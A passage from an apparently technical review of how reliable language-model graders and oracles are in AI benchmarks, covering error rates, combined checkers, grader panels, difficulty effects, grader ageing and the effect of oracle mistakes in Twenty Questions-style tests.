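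| general-verifier | Hard-to-verify mathematics (Tao and colleagues) | 50% |

Settings also matter within a single study. Tao and colleagues also tested a version of Math-Verify that ships with the Verl training software. It accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, which gave it the highest J of the checkers they tried, including the language models.

False-positive rates depend on where the wrong answers come from. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model, which scores a response without seeing a reference, so the evaluator must choose a passing score. Tao and colleagues set a high threshold and found that the model accepted 62% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the same model accepted 61% of correct answers but only 2% of wrong ones. Researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting responses, while Tao and colleagues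 used mistakes that models had made. Real mistakes are probably more plausible and so harder to detect. Models usually lean towards accepting answers, and the test that Gupta and Joshi cite is also an exception to that.

Many studies report only raw agreement with human labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language-model graders and warn in *Reliability without Validity* that raw agreement overstates a grader's ability to tell good answers from bad. A published rate is most useful when the study's questions, tested models, references and grader settings resemble those of the planned evaluation.

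All these rates apply to honest answers. A grader's error rate can be much higher on responses that people or models write to fool it.

### When to pay for a stronger model

A reference answer reduces a strong grader's advantage but does not remove it. With human-written references, GPT-4o reached an agreement of 0.81 on the finance and reasoning questions it could not answer, while Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.56 on those it could not answer. A stronger model is most likely to be worth its price when the answers are long, the grader must give partial credit, or no reliable reference exists. The same applies to hard problems, since Omni-Judge fell further behind GPT-5 mini as the problems became more difficult.

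However, price and reputation are not enough for choosing a grader. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, compared three graders with human raters on 48 tasks. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, agreed with the raters on 91.1% of verdicts, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the responses, so the two Claude models were grading responses from their own model family, and self-preference may have contributed to the result.

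A strong model can also help without grading every answer. Xu, Li and colleagues used two large models to find a rule-based checker's errors, but considered these models too expensive for routine use. They then trained a small model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected.

### What to ask the grader

More elaborate instructions do not reliably improve a grader. In the test for *L2-Bench*, a prompt that asked for a verdict based on the reference answer did better than one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues rephrased their grading prompt and found no meaningful change. But including the original question raised Llama's strict agreement from 165 answers to 179 in *Climate Finance Bench*, presumably because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question.

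A narrower task for the grader can help more than a longer prompt. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* compared two designs for grading open-ended answers. In one, the model scored each answer on a five-point scale. In the other, the model only named the category of error, and a fixed table converted it into a score.

The researchers used these scores to make 48 comparisons between rules for deciding which answers to trust. When the grader used the five-point scale, its systematic error was in the opposite direction to the difference in human scores in 29 comparisons for one model and 21 for another. When it used error categories, this happened in 4 comparisons for each model. The fixed table, rather than the model, sets the weight of each kind of error, and the evaluator can change the weights without collecting new verdicts.

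### Rules first, then a model

Rules and models have complementary weaknesses, so a common design accepts whatever the rules accept and sends only the rejected answers to a model. Fewer answers then need a model call. An answer passes if either checker accepts it, so compared with the rules alone, sensitivity can only rise and specificity can only fall. If the rules accept a share r of correct answers, and the model accepts a share m of the correct answers that the rules reject, the combined sensitivity is

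r + (1 − r)·m

Here, m is the model's sensitivity on correct answers that the rules rejected, not its overall sensitivity. The answers that rules reject tend to be difficult for models too. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics datasets, Qwen2.5 1.5B accepted 88% of all correct answers but only 45% of those that Math-Verify had rejected. For general-verifier, the figures were 96% and 84%. An evaluator should therefore choose the second checker by testing candidates on answers that the rules rejected.

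Huang, Zeng and colleagues also tested combinations of checkers on Skywork-OR1. Math-Verify alone accepted 88% of correct answers, with 99% precision. Adding Qwen2.5 1.5B behind it raised the share of correct answers accepted to 92% but lowered precision to 95%. Adding general-verifier instead raised the share to 98%, with 98% precision.

The second check is not always an improvement, because it brings its own false positives. From the published precision figures, one can estimate that Qwen accepted about 7% of the wrong answers that reached it and general-verifier about 3%. Suppose that these rates also hold for other tested models, and that the rules accept 88% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The average scores would then be:

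| True accuracy | Rules only | Rules, then Qwen2.5 1.5B | Rules, then general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 79.2% | 84.8% | 88.6% |

Both combinations come closer to the truth than the rules alone when the tested model is strong. When the model is weak and gives mostly wrong answers, the added false positives outweigh the gain, and the rules alone come closest. So if a benchmark is so hard that most models fail most of it, the second checker needs very high specificity.

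### Panels of graders

Another way to combine graders is to have several models mark every answer and take a majority vote. The vote will be more accurate than any one grader if each is usually right and their errors are independent, but language models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. If the models had made independent errors at the same individual rates, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

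The correlation between the graders' errors gives a measure of how many independent votes the panel is worth. For k graders whose errors have an average correlation of c, the formula is

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)·c)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine graders provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Five graders already provide almost 2.0, and at that correlation no number of graders could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Difficult items make all graders more likely to err, but a rough allowance for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Weighting the votes by each grader's accuracy helped little.

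These items are more open to interpretation than most answer checking, where a reference settles many cases, so the figure of two votes may not carry over exactly. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern. The median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single grader and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. The three models also tended to repeat the errors of a different, cheaper type of grader. On 92 mistakes that grader made on health answers, 55.8% of the models' verdicts matched its wrong verdict, compared with the 27.5% expected if they had erred independently.

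In both studies the best single grader has an unfair advantage, because the researchers identified it on the same items they used for the comparison. An evaluator without human labels does not know which grader is best, and a panel at least protects against choosing a bad one. A panel can also limit the effect of one unusually harsh or lenient member. For that reason *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, uses the median score of three open-weight models from different developers. To show how the panel scores answers of known quality, *GPBam* also has it grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts.

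### Majority vote or veto

A majority vote works badly when most graders lean the same way, for example when each of five graders accepts 96% of correct answers but also 60% of wrong ones (assuming for now that their errors are independent). A minority veto instead rejects an answer when a set number of graders, fewer than half, reject it.

| Rule for rejecting an answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
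|---|---|---|---|
| One grader's verdict | 96.0% | 40.0% | 0.36 |
| At least three of five reject it (majority) | 99.9% | 31.7% | 0.32 |
| At least two of five reject it | 98.5% | 66.3% | 0.65 |
| At least one of five rejects it | 81.5% | 92.2% | 0.74 |

The majority vote is worse than a single grader here because each grader detects a wrong answer less than half the time, so those that detect it are usually outvoted. A veto by two graders raises specificity sharply and sensitivity slightly. A veto by one has the highest J but would limit a perfect model to a score of 81.5%. The evaluator needs some human labels to decide how many rejections a veto should require.

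Correlated errors reduce the gain from a veto, as they do for a majority vote. If all five graders always gave the same verdict, every row in the table would match the first. A veto is the wrong choice for rule-based checkers, which err mostly by rejecting correct answers. It makes more sense to accept an answer when any one of them accepts it.

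## Why graders fail more often on harder answers

A grader's error rates are averages over the questions in a test, and they often rise as the questions get harder. A grader that has a reference answer may have to work out whether two complicated expressions are equal, and one that doesn't tends to fail on problems it could not have solved itself. These errors matter more as models improve, because better models gain their extra points mostly on hard problems.

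### When equality takes a proof

One Omni-MATH problem, from a Chinese team selection test, arranges the numbers from 1 to n in any order and pairs them with the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on. It asks for the minimum of the sum you get by adding up the smaller number from each pair. The minimum occurs when the numbers run downwards from n, and the reference answer leaves it as a sum:

min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)

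GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, which is n(n + 1)/3 rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the formula also gives 7, which is 20/3 rounded up.

Showing that the two agree for every n takes more work. The odd number is the smaller one (or ties) in the first k pairs, where k is (n + 2)/3 rounded down, and the first k odd numbers add up to k². The remaining terms run from n − k down to 1. The total is therefore

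k² + (n − k)(n − k + 1)/2

If n = 3m, then k = m and the total is m² + m(2m + 1) = m(3m + 1), which equals n(n + 1)/3. The cases n = 3m + 1 and n = 3m + 2 work the same way, and rounding up matters only when n = 3m + 1.

Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it contained a rounding function and the reference did not. GPT-5 mini accepted it after finding the reference sum in GPT-5's written solution and checking the step from the sum to the formula by splitting the sum as above. If GPT-5 mini had received only the final formula, it would have had to find the connection itself. Ballon and colleagues report that two mathematicians, with help from several language models, confirmed that the expressions are equal. A program could also have compared them for n = 1 to 20. One mismatch would have proved them unequal, and twenty matches would have been strong evidence, but not proof, of equality.

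### Two graders on the same answers

To separate grader errors from faulty problems, a mathematician on the team read all 4,428 Omni-MATH problem statements twice. The team edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as unsuitable for grading against a short reference answer. The 247 include 115 requests for a proof, 61 problems with images, 54 requests for an estimate and 25 defective entries such as duplicates, and some have more than one tag. The revised dataset is called Omni-MATH-2. Five models then answered the 4,181 untagged problems, and both graders marked every answer.

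The last four columns of the table show Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points, for each quarter of the problems by difficulty.

| Tested model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Easiest quarter | Second | Third | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
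| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |

Kimi overtakes Gemini under Omni-Judge because Gemini's score falls by 6.5 points while Kimi's barely changes. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, the gap between the graders widens at each higher difficulty level. For the other two models, the gap changes sign, and Omni-Judge gives higher scores than the other grader on the hardest problems.

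Two graders can give similar overall scores while disagreeing on many answers. GPT-5's two scores differ by about one point, or 44 answers, but the graders disagreed on 338 of its answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the score.

Factors other than difficulty also contribute. In calculus, Omni-Judge's scores were lower for all five models, by 3.0 to 11.7 points, while in discrete mathematics the differences ranged from −6.2 to +3.2. This is probably because calculus answers are often expressions with many equivalent forms, whereas many discrete problems end in a whole number. Length may also matter. Omni-Judge was limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in total and 300 for its verdict. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so some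 may have exceeded the total limit.

### Which grader was wrong

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements about GPT-5's answers. They set aside 14 that came from dataset errors, and could say which grader was wrong in 84 of the rest. Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of those 84 (96.4%). Its most common fault was misjudging whether the answer and the reference were equivalent, which they recorded 75 times. They also recorded 10 failures to follow instructions and 2 errors in extracting the answer.

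Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, not 96.4% of all answers. If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge was wrong and GPT-5 mini right on about 274 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 6.5%. Omni-Judge's total error rate would be higher if both graders made the same mistake on other answers, but the mathematicians did not examine cases where the graders agreed.

Omni-Judge probably rejected many correct answers from Gemini and DeepSeek, which had the largest gaps, but the audit covered only GPT-5's answers. The study also used only two graders, each with one prompt, so it cannot show how error depends on difficulty for graders in general.

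The researchers also did not systematically revise the reference answers. In 9 of the 14 dataset errors, GPT-5 mini gave the mathematically wrong verdict, usually because it followed a faulty reference. If faulty references are more common among the hardest problems, they could partly explain Omni-Judge's higher scores for GPT-5 and Kimi on those problems.

### Problems that neither grader could mark

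The stronger grader had little advantage when the task did not fit the grading method. Manual inspection confirmed that GPT-5 was right to refuse 28 problems with missing images, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 refusals wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

Estimation problems failed in a similar way. One asks how many whole numbers up to 1,000,000 are "almost square", and awards points according to how close the estimate A is to the true count C:

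25 − 65·|A − C|/min(A, C)

Both graders often rejected strong estimates because neither applied the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5 answered 143,498 when the true count was 130,348. That answer earns 18.44 out of 25 points under the rule, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong because the two numbers differ.

On a problem that asked for a proof or a disproof, GPT-5 wrote "True" and gave a proof. The reference answer was only that the statement was proven, and Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it didn't match.

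The graders disagreed on 176 of the five models' answers to the tagged problems. Omni-Judge was wrong in 64.8% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 6.8%. The rest were too ambiguous to settle or had no reference. A better grader therefore helps with some unsuitable problems, but it cannot fairly grade a justified refusal if its only options are "matches the reference" and "does not match". Ballon and colleagues recommend also allowing outcomes such as partial credit and abstention.

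### The link between solving and grading

The link between difficulty and grader error is clearest for graders that get no reference answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and graders on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They had each model attempt each problem 64 times, defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, and then had every model grade a sample of the responses from all 15.

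Graders accepted fewer correct responses as problems became harder. Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o, as the grader, rejected 49.0% of the correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

The graders' written explanations suggest that some errors arose because graders often solved the problem themselves and compared the response with their own answer. A grader that got the problem wrong could then reject a correct response. Another model, given the correct answers, checked GPT-4o's explanations for such mistakes and found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. This makes them an important cause, but most of the rejections remain unexplained.

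A grader that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the grader always chooses a wrong one. It then rejects every correct response, so its sensitivity is 0. It accepts a wrong response only when that response matches its own choice, which happens half the time if wrong choices are spread evenly, so its specificity is 0.5. Youden's J is 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and such a grader would give better models lower scores. With ten options, the grader's choice matches a wrong response less often, so J is only about −0.11. Zhou and colleagues found graders performing below chance on hard reasoning questions with few options, but not in mathematics, where answers are open-ended.

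Choosing the grader that solves the most problems works best at medium difficulty, where the correlation between solving and grading ability was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both graded with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. A grader can also know the right answer and still miss a flaw in someone else's argument. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their grading accuracy differed by about 0.1.

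The type of task matters too. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) contains 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same question. The paper compared how often models solved these questions with how often they chose the correct response. A choice counted only if the model made it again when the responses were swapped.

| Model | Solved, all questions | Chose correctly, all questions | Solved, coding | Chose correctly, coding |
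|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The overall figures are close, but all four models were better at writing code than at telling correct code from incorrect code. There were only 42 coding pairs, so the exact differences are uncertain. In mathematics, GPT-4o scored higher at judging than at solving, choosing correctly in 75.0% of pairs and solving 58.9% of the questions. These models are now old, and the chance of guessing correctly differs between the two tasks, so the table shows a relationship between the abilities but does not establish which is easier in general.

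*JudgeBench* also shows how hard it is for a model to detect its own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct response in 64.3% of pairs written by GPT-4o, but in only 44.8% of pairs it had written itself. The other four graders also did worse on Claude's pairs, but by no more than about 7 percentage points.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, and that they miss small errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit marking criteria improved their accuracy.

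With a correct reference answer, a grader's accuracy depends less on its ability to solve the problem. Krumdick and colleagues found that a small model with a human-written reference can grade questions that it cannot answer. The grader must still recognize when an answer is equivalent to the reference, as in the permutation example, and a reference that gives only the final answer does not help it check an argument step by step.

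### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, graders rejected a smaller share of wrong responses when the tested model was stronger, but problem difficulty had no consistent effect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop does not simply come from the stronger model failing on different problems.

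Weak models often contradict themselves, make mistakes in arithmetic or give no final answer, and a grader can notice these faults without solving the problem. A model that checked 98,782 wrong responses for such faults found fewer of them in responses from stronger models. A strong model may overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a coherent solution with a wrong answer.

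Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, so similar tendencies may have contributed to that drop. But the pattern held for nearly all the graders and in all three subjects. It also held, though more mildly, for two graders that reason at length before giving a verdict.

### How a grader goes out of date

A grader's error rates can change even if the grader stays the same, because the responses it receives change. GPT-4o, for example, accepts 99.4% of correct answers to the easiest problems but only 51% of correct answers to the hardest.

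| | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Correct answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 450 | 50 | 473 | 95% |
| This year's model | 500 | 400 | 701 | 78% |

True accuracy rose by 40 points, but the share of answers that were both correct and accepted rose by only about 23 points. Someone who validated the grader on last year's model would expect it to accept 95% of this year's correct answers. On any one problem, the graders that Zhou and colleagues tested were slightly more likely to accept a correct response from a stronger model. The loss here comes entirely from hard problems making up a larger share of the correct answers.

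A fall in specificity has the opposite effect and raises the score. For example, a different grader might accept 95% of correct responses from both models, while its specificity falls from 0.68 on last year's model to 0.17 on this year's. If the models' true accuracies are 40% and 80%, their average scores will be 57% and 93%. Correcting the new score with last year's error rates would give an estimate of 96%, which is even further from 80% than the raw score. Evaluators therefore need to recheck a grader on responses from the models under test, including enough responses to hard problems.

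These examples use rates from graders without a reference. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that graders with a reference also get worse as models improve. Omni-MATH-2 supports part of this hypothesis, since its two graders' scores diverged on harder problems for three of the five models. However, it did not follow any grader across generations of models.

Graders trained specifically for marking have a further problem, because newer models soon overtake the ones that produced their training responses. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to choose the correct one of two responses to a question, without a reference answer. They trained each model with three methods on each of two sets of responses, which gave nine graders per set. One set came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the other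 from mostly newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

All nine graders trained on the weaker models' responses were less accurate on the stronger models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the stronger models' responses instead improved accuracy on those responses in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Eight of the nine graders trained on the stronger models' responses did better on those responses than on the weaker models'. Much of the drop in performance therefore seems to come from a mismatch between the responses a grader was trained on and those it grades, not simply from the stronger models' responses being harder to judge.

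An evaluator can sometimes update an older grader instead of training a new one. Further training on newer responses reduced three older graders' accuracy loss on stronger models' responses from 5.5 to 2.9 points, from 3.2 to 0.8 and from 1.6 to 0.4. Graders trained only on the newer responses also remained usable for older models. Their accuracy on the older models' responses ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than that of graders trained on those responses.

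New questions can lower a grader's accuracy even more than responses from new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, graders were less accurate on questions they had never seen than on training-set questions paired with new responses, by between 2.1 and 10.2 points. A benchmark that replaces its problems every year to keep them out of training data therefore also makes its trained grader judge questions it wasn't trained on.

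## Models that play the oracle or the user in interactive tests

A wrong reply from an oracle or a simulated user can mislead the tested model for the rest of the test, whereas a grader's mistake affects only one verdict. An error rate that would barely change a grader's scores can therefore make the results of an interactive test unreliable.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose the hidden object is one of 2^20, or about a million, candidates. A yes-or-no question can at best halve the number that remain, so a perfect strategy needs 20 answers. If each answer is wrong independently with probability e, and the strategy never rechecks an answer, it succeeds only when all 20 are right. The probability of that is

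(1 − e)^20

A perfect player wins 98% of games when the oracle's error rate e is 0.001, 67% when it is 0.02 and 36% when it is 0.05.

The player can't notice the mistake, because every sequence of 20 answers fits exactly one candidate, and a sequence with a wrong answer fits a wrong candidate. No other strategy can do better with 20 questions if all candidates are equally likely. There are 2^20 possible answer sequences, and the player names one candidate after each. For any candidate, the probability of a particular sequence is at most (1 − e)^20, so the average chance of success can't be higher than that.

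An audit therefore has to be large to show that an oracle rarely makes errors. If an audit finds no errors in 300 answers, the true error rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, 18% of 20-question games would contain an error. An audit would need about 3,000 answers without an error to lower that limit to 0.1%.

### What extra questions can recover

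With more than 20 questions, a player can check earlier answers. Mathematicians call this the Rényi–Ulam game, after Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam, who each asked how many questions it takes to find a hidden object when some of the answers may be lies. If there is at most one lie in n answers, each candidate can produce n + 1 answer sequences: the truthful one, and one for each place where the lie could occur. Two candidates cannot share a sequence, or the player could not tell them apart, so n must satisfy

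2^20 × (n + 1) ≤ 2^n

The smallest such n is 25, and Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough. Later results give 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three.

An oracle that errs at random can make more mistakes than a strategy allows for. The table shows how often each strategy is guaranteed to find the right candidate.

| Strategy | Questions | Success at e = 0.02 | Success at e = 0.05 |
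|---|---|---|---|
| Halving without checks | 20 | 67% | 36% |
| Allows for one wrong answer | 25 | 91% | 64% |
| Allows for two wrong answers | 29 | 98% | 82% |
| Allows for three wrong answers | 33 | over 99% | 92% |
| Asks everything three times and takes the majority | 60 | 98% | 86% |

In the last row, the majority is wrong when at least two of the three answers are wrong. The probability of this is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 0.7% at e = 0.05. Most of the questions in this strategy confirm answers that were already right. Asking a third time only when the first two answers differ gives the same success rate with about 42 questions on average.

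Information theory sets a limit on what any strategy can achieve. An answer that is wrong with probability e carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e·log₂(e) − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

At e = 0.05, each answer gives 0.71 bits. Finding one of 2^20 candidates takes 20 bits, so the player needs about 28 questions (20/0.71), and a few more to be reliable.

Noisy binary search comes close to this limit. It keeps a probability for every candidate and asks the question that splits the total probability most evenly. If e = 0.05 and the answer is "yes", it multiplies the probabilities of the candidates that fit the answer by 0.95 and the rest by 0.05, then rescales them all to add up to 1. A wrong answer lowers the true candidate's probability, but not to zero, so later answers can raise it again.

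An evaluator can also keep the 20-question limit and use fewer candidates. Twenty answers at e = 0.05 carry at most about 14 bits, and identifying one of 500 candidates takes only about 9, so the tested model can use some questions to check earlier answers. However, it has little reason to do so unless its instructions mention that answers may be wrong.

### Why repeating a question may not help

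The 86% success rate for majority voting holds only if the oracle's errors are independent across repeats of a question. If the oracle misunderstands 5% of questions and gives the same wrong answer each time, asking three times leaves the success rate at 36%.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini answer a set of Twenty Questions queries three times each, at a temperature of 0.6. All three replies agreed on about 92% to 93% of the questions. In a separate check, the model's answers differed from a human annotator's about 5% of the time. If those differences were random errors, independent from one reply to the next, all three replies would have agreed on only about 85% of the questions, so many of the differences probably recur when the same question is asked again.

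Asking different models may not help either. Asked whether a T-Rex is a living thing, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B answered "no", presumably because the species is extinct, while GPT-5.4 and the annotator answered "yes". A majority vote of the three models would have been wrong. A player who suspects a mistake should ask a different question that bears on the same fact, such as whether the object is an animal.

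### One oracle with two error rates

These checks come from MT-InfoSeek, Huang and colleagues' test suite for measuring how well models ask for missing information. The researchers also tested whether the oracle's errors could explain the tested models' failures at Twenty Questions. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, labelled the questions, and the researchers kept the 1,669 turns on which both gave the same definite "yes" or "no". The oracle, GPT-5 mini, was wrong on 0.1% of these turns. The guesser lost 72% of the 111 games in this audit, or about 80, but only one game had an identifiable oracle error, so the errors found this way could explain at most one loss.

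But the 0.1% applies only to questions with clear answers, because the audit left out turns on which the reference models disagreed or gave no definite answer. An oracle is most likely to be wrong on those turns. The human annotator labelled 300 questions without seeing the oracle's replies, and agreed with GPT-5 mini on 95.3% of those about animals, places and food and 94.0% of those about other objects. If every disagreement were an oracle error, and errors were independent, only about a third of 20-question games would be free of errors.

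Many of the disagreements concern borderline questions, where the choice is between a definite answer and "pass". Qwen3-30B answered "yes" when asked whether Mount Rushmore is man-made, while the annotator and the two GPT models passed. A definite answer to a borderline question can rule out the right candidate, whereas a needless pass only wastes a turn. If an oracle passes on 5% of questions at random, finding one of 2^20 candidates takes about 21 questions, compared with about 28 when it gets 5% of answers wrong. An audit should therefore count needless passes separately from unwarranted definite answers.

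Other results suggest that the guessers caused many of their own losses. When several models received the same finished dialogue, including the oracle's replies, the stronger ones identified the object more often. Models also stopped asking questions too early in logic puzzles where a program supplied every answer.

The oracle's role is harder in the suite's clinical task, where the tested model asks about a patient in its own words and the oracle decides which item on a diagnostic pathway, if any, the question refers to. The researchers checked 200 replies by hand and found clear mismatches in 7% and borderline matches in another 5%. In one mismatch, the oracle treated a question about the type of hair loss as a question about how long it had lasted.

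Some of these cases withhold four findings from the tested model. If 7% of replies are mismatches, about a quarter of those cases would have a mismatch in at least one of the four replies that matter. The mismatch rate was 5% for questions from GPT-5 and 9% for questions from a smaller Qwen model. This difference could be chance, since there were only about 100 replies for each model, but a real difference would mean that the oracle's accuracy depends on how the tested model phrases its questions.

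### What changing the oracle can show

Another way to check an oracle is to replace it and see whether the scores change. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, did this with a game in which the tested model asks about a hidden object's material, shape, size and surface to work out which of eight actions, such as piercing, the object makes possible.

Qwen3-14B played the oracle, using a description of the object to answer questions. It agreed with human labels on 93.4% of 300 questions, but its accuracy ranged from 98.0% on questions about material to 84.8% on those about size. GPT-5 agreed with the labels on 95.5%. The researchers reran all 1,009 games for six of the 15 models they tested, using GPT-5 as the oracle.

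| Tested model | Success with Qwen3-14B as oracle | Success with GPT-5 as oracle | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 37.9% | +2.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.9% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.4% | 27.9% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3% | 24.7% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.1% | 23.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.8% | 24.4% | +1.6 |

No score moved by more than 2.6 points. Jiang and colleagues write that the ranking did not change, but in their figures GPT-5 mini overtakes Qwen3.5-9B. They also added prompt rules that link physical properties to uses, and they write that these rules have the same direction of effect with both oracles. In their figures, however, the rules raise MiniMax's score by 0.6 points with the Qwen oracle and lower it by 1.5 points with GPT-5. Both reversals are small enough to be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

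The stable scores also don't show that oracle errors are harmless, because the two oracles differ by only 2.1 points in accuracy. If errors are independent, 26% of 20-question games would be free of them with Qwen3-14B as the oracle and 40% with GPT-5, so most games of that length would contain an error with either oracle. A better test would compare the usual oracle with one that is almost never wrong, or add known errors and measure how far the scores fall.

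Both GPT models did better with the GPT oracle, and both Qwen models did better with the Qwen oracle. This could be chance, but models from one family may interpret words such as "smooth" or "large" in the same way, which would give them an advantage when one of them plays the oracle. An evaluator who compares model families should therefore try oracles from more than one family.

The check on the models' questions had a much larger effect than the choice of oracle. Before each question reached the oracle, Qwen3-14B checked that it asked about exactly one physical property. Three rejections in a row ended the game as a loss, which happened in 36.4% of GPT-5 mini's games. Excluding all games that ended this way raises GPT-5 mini's success rate from 22.8% to 35.8% and moves it from twelfth to seventh among the 15 models. Jiang and colleagues again describe the overall ranking as unchanged.

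Some of the rejections were probably correct, because the instructions forbid questions about an object's function, but others may have been the checker's mistakes. An evaluator should report these games separately, as with answers in the wrong format.

### When each model is its own oracle

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, used a statistical model to try to separate oracle errors from poor play. The player sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a *Tarsius glis*, and has to discover the rule they share, in this case that they are animals. On each of up to 20 turns, it can test three new items or guess the rule. Twelve models played 100 games each, with separate calls to the same model serving as the oracle.

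A human annotator checked one randomly chosen test turn and one guess per game. Most models were right on 85% to 95% of these turns. The researchers flagged a game if the oracle was wrong on either turn, then estimated how these flagged errors and the player's testing strategy affected success across all 1,200 games.

Strategy had a large effect. Players that mostly tested items they expected to fit their current hypothesis succeeded much less often than players that tried to disprove it. The flag had no credible effect, with an estimated 12% reduction in the odds of success (95% interval from a 34% reduction to an 18% increase). For a player that would otherwise win half its games, that interval corresponds to a win rate of about 40% to 54%, so the data do not rule out a substantial loss.

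The researchers' method of measuring oracle error also makes its effect harder to see. Suppose a game has ten test turns, the oracle is wrong on 8% of them, and any error lowers the chance of success from 50% to 30%. Checking one turn per game finds an error in 8% of games. But 53% of the other games contain an error on an unchecked turn, so their average success rate is 39% instead of 50%. Comparing the two groups therefore shows a loss of 9 points when the real loss is 20. If each additional error lowers the success rate by the same amount, the comparison recovers the effect of one error but does not measure the combined effect of all the errors in a game.

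The flag overstates the oracle's error rate per turn, because it covers two turns, but it understates the share of games that contain an error. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that the flag probably overstates the error rate, which would make their result conservative. But if one error can spoil a game, the share of games with an error is the relevant measure.

The oracle also decides whether a guess is correct, so its errors can raise a player's success rate as well as lower it. If it accepts 5% of wrong guesses, a player that makes seven wrong guesses has a 30% chance of an undeserved win. Llama 4 Maverick averaged almost seven guesses per game, and GLM-5 about one. A single estimate of oracle error combines these undeserved wins with the losses caused by misleading replies, and the two partly cancel out.

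Strategy therefore clearly matters a great deal in this game, but oracle errors may matter too. The annotator's 2,400 labels could have covered every turn of at least 120 games, which would have shown how many errors each game contained. Using the same oracle for all twelve players would also have helped, because a weak player would not automatically have had a weak oracle.

### Simulated users that make mistakes

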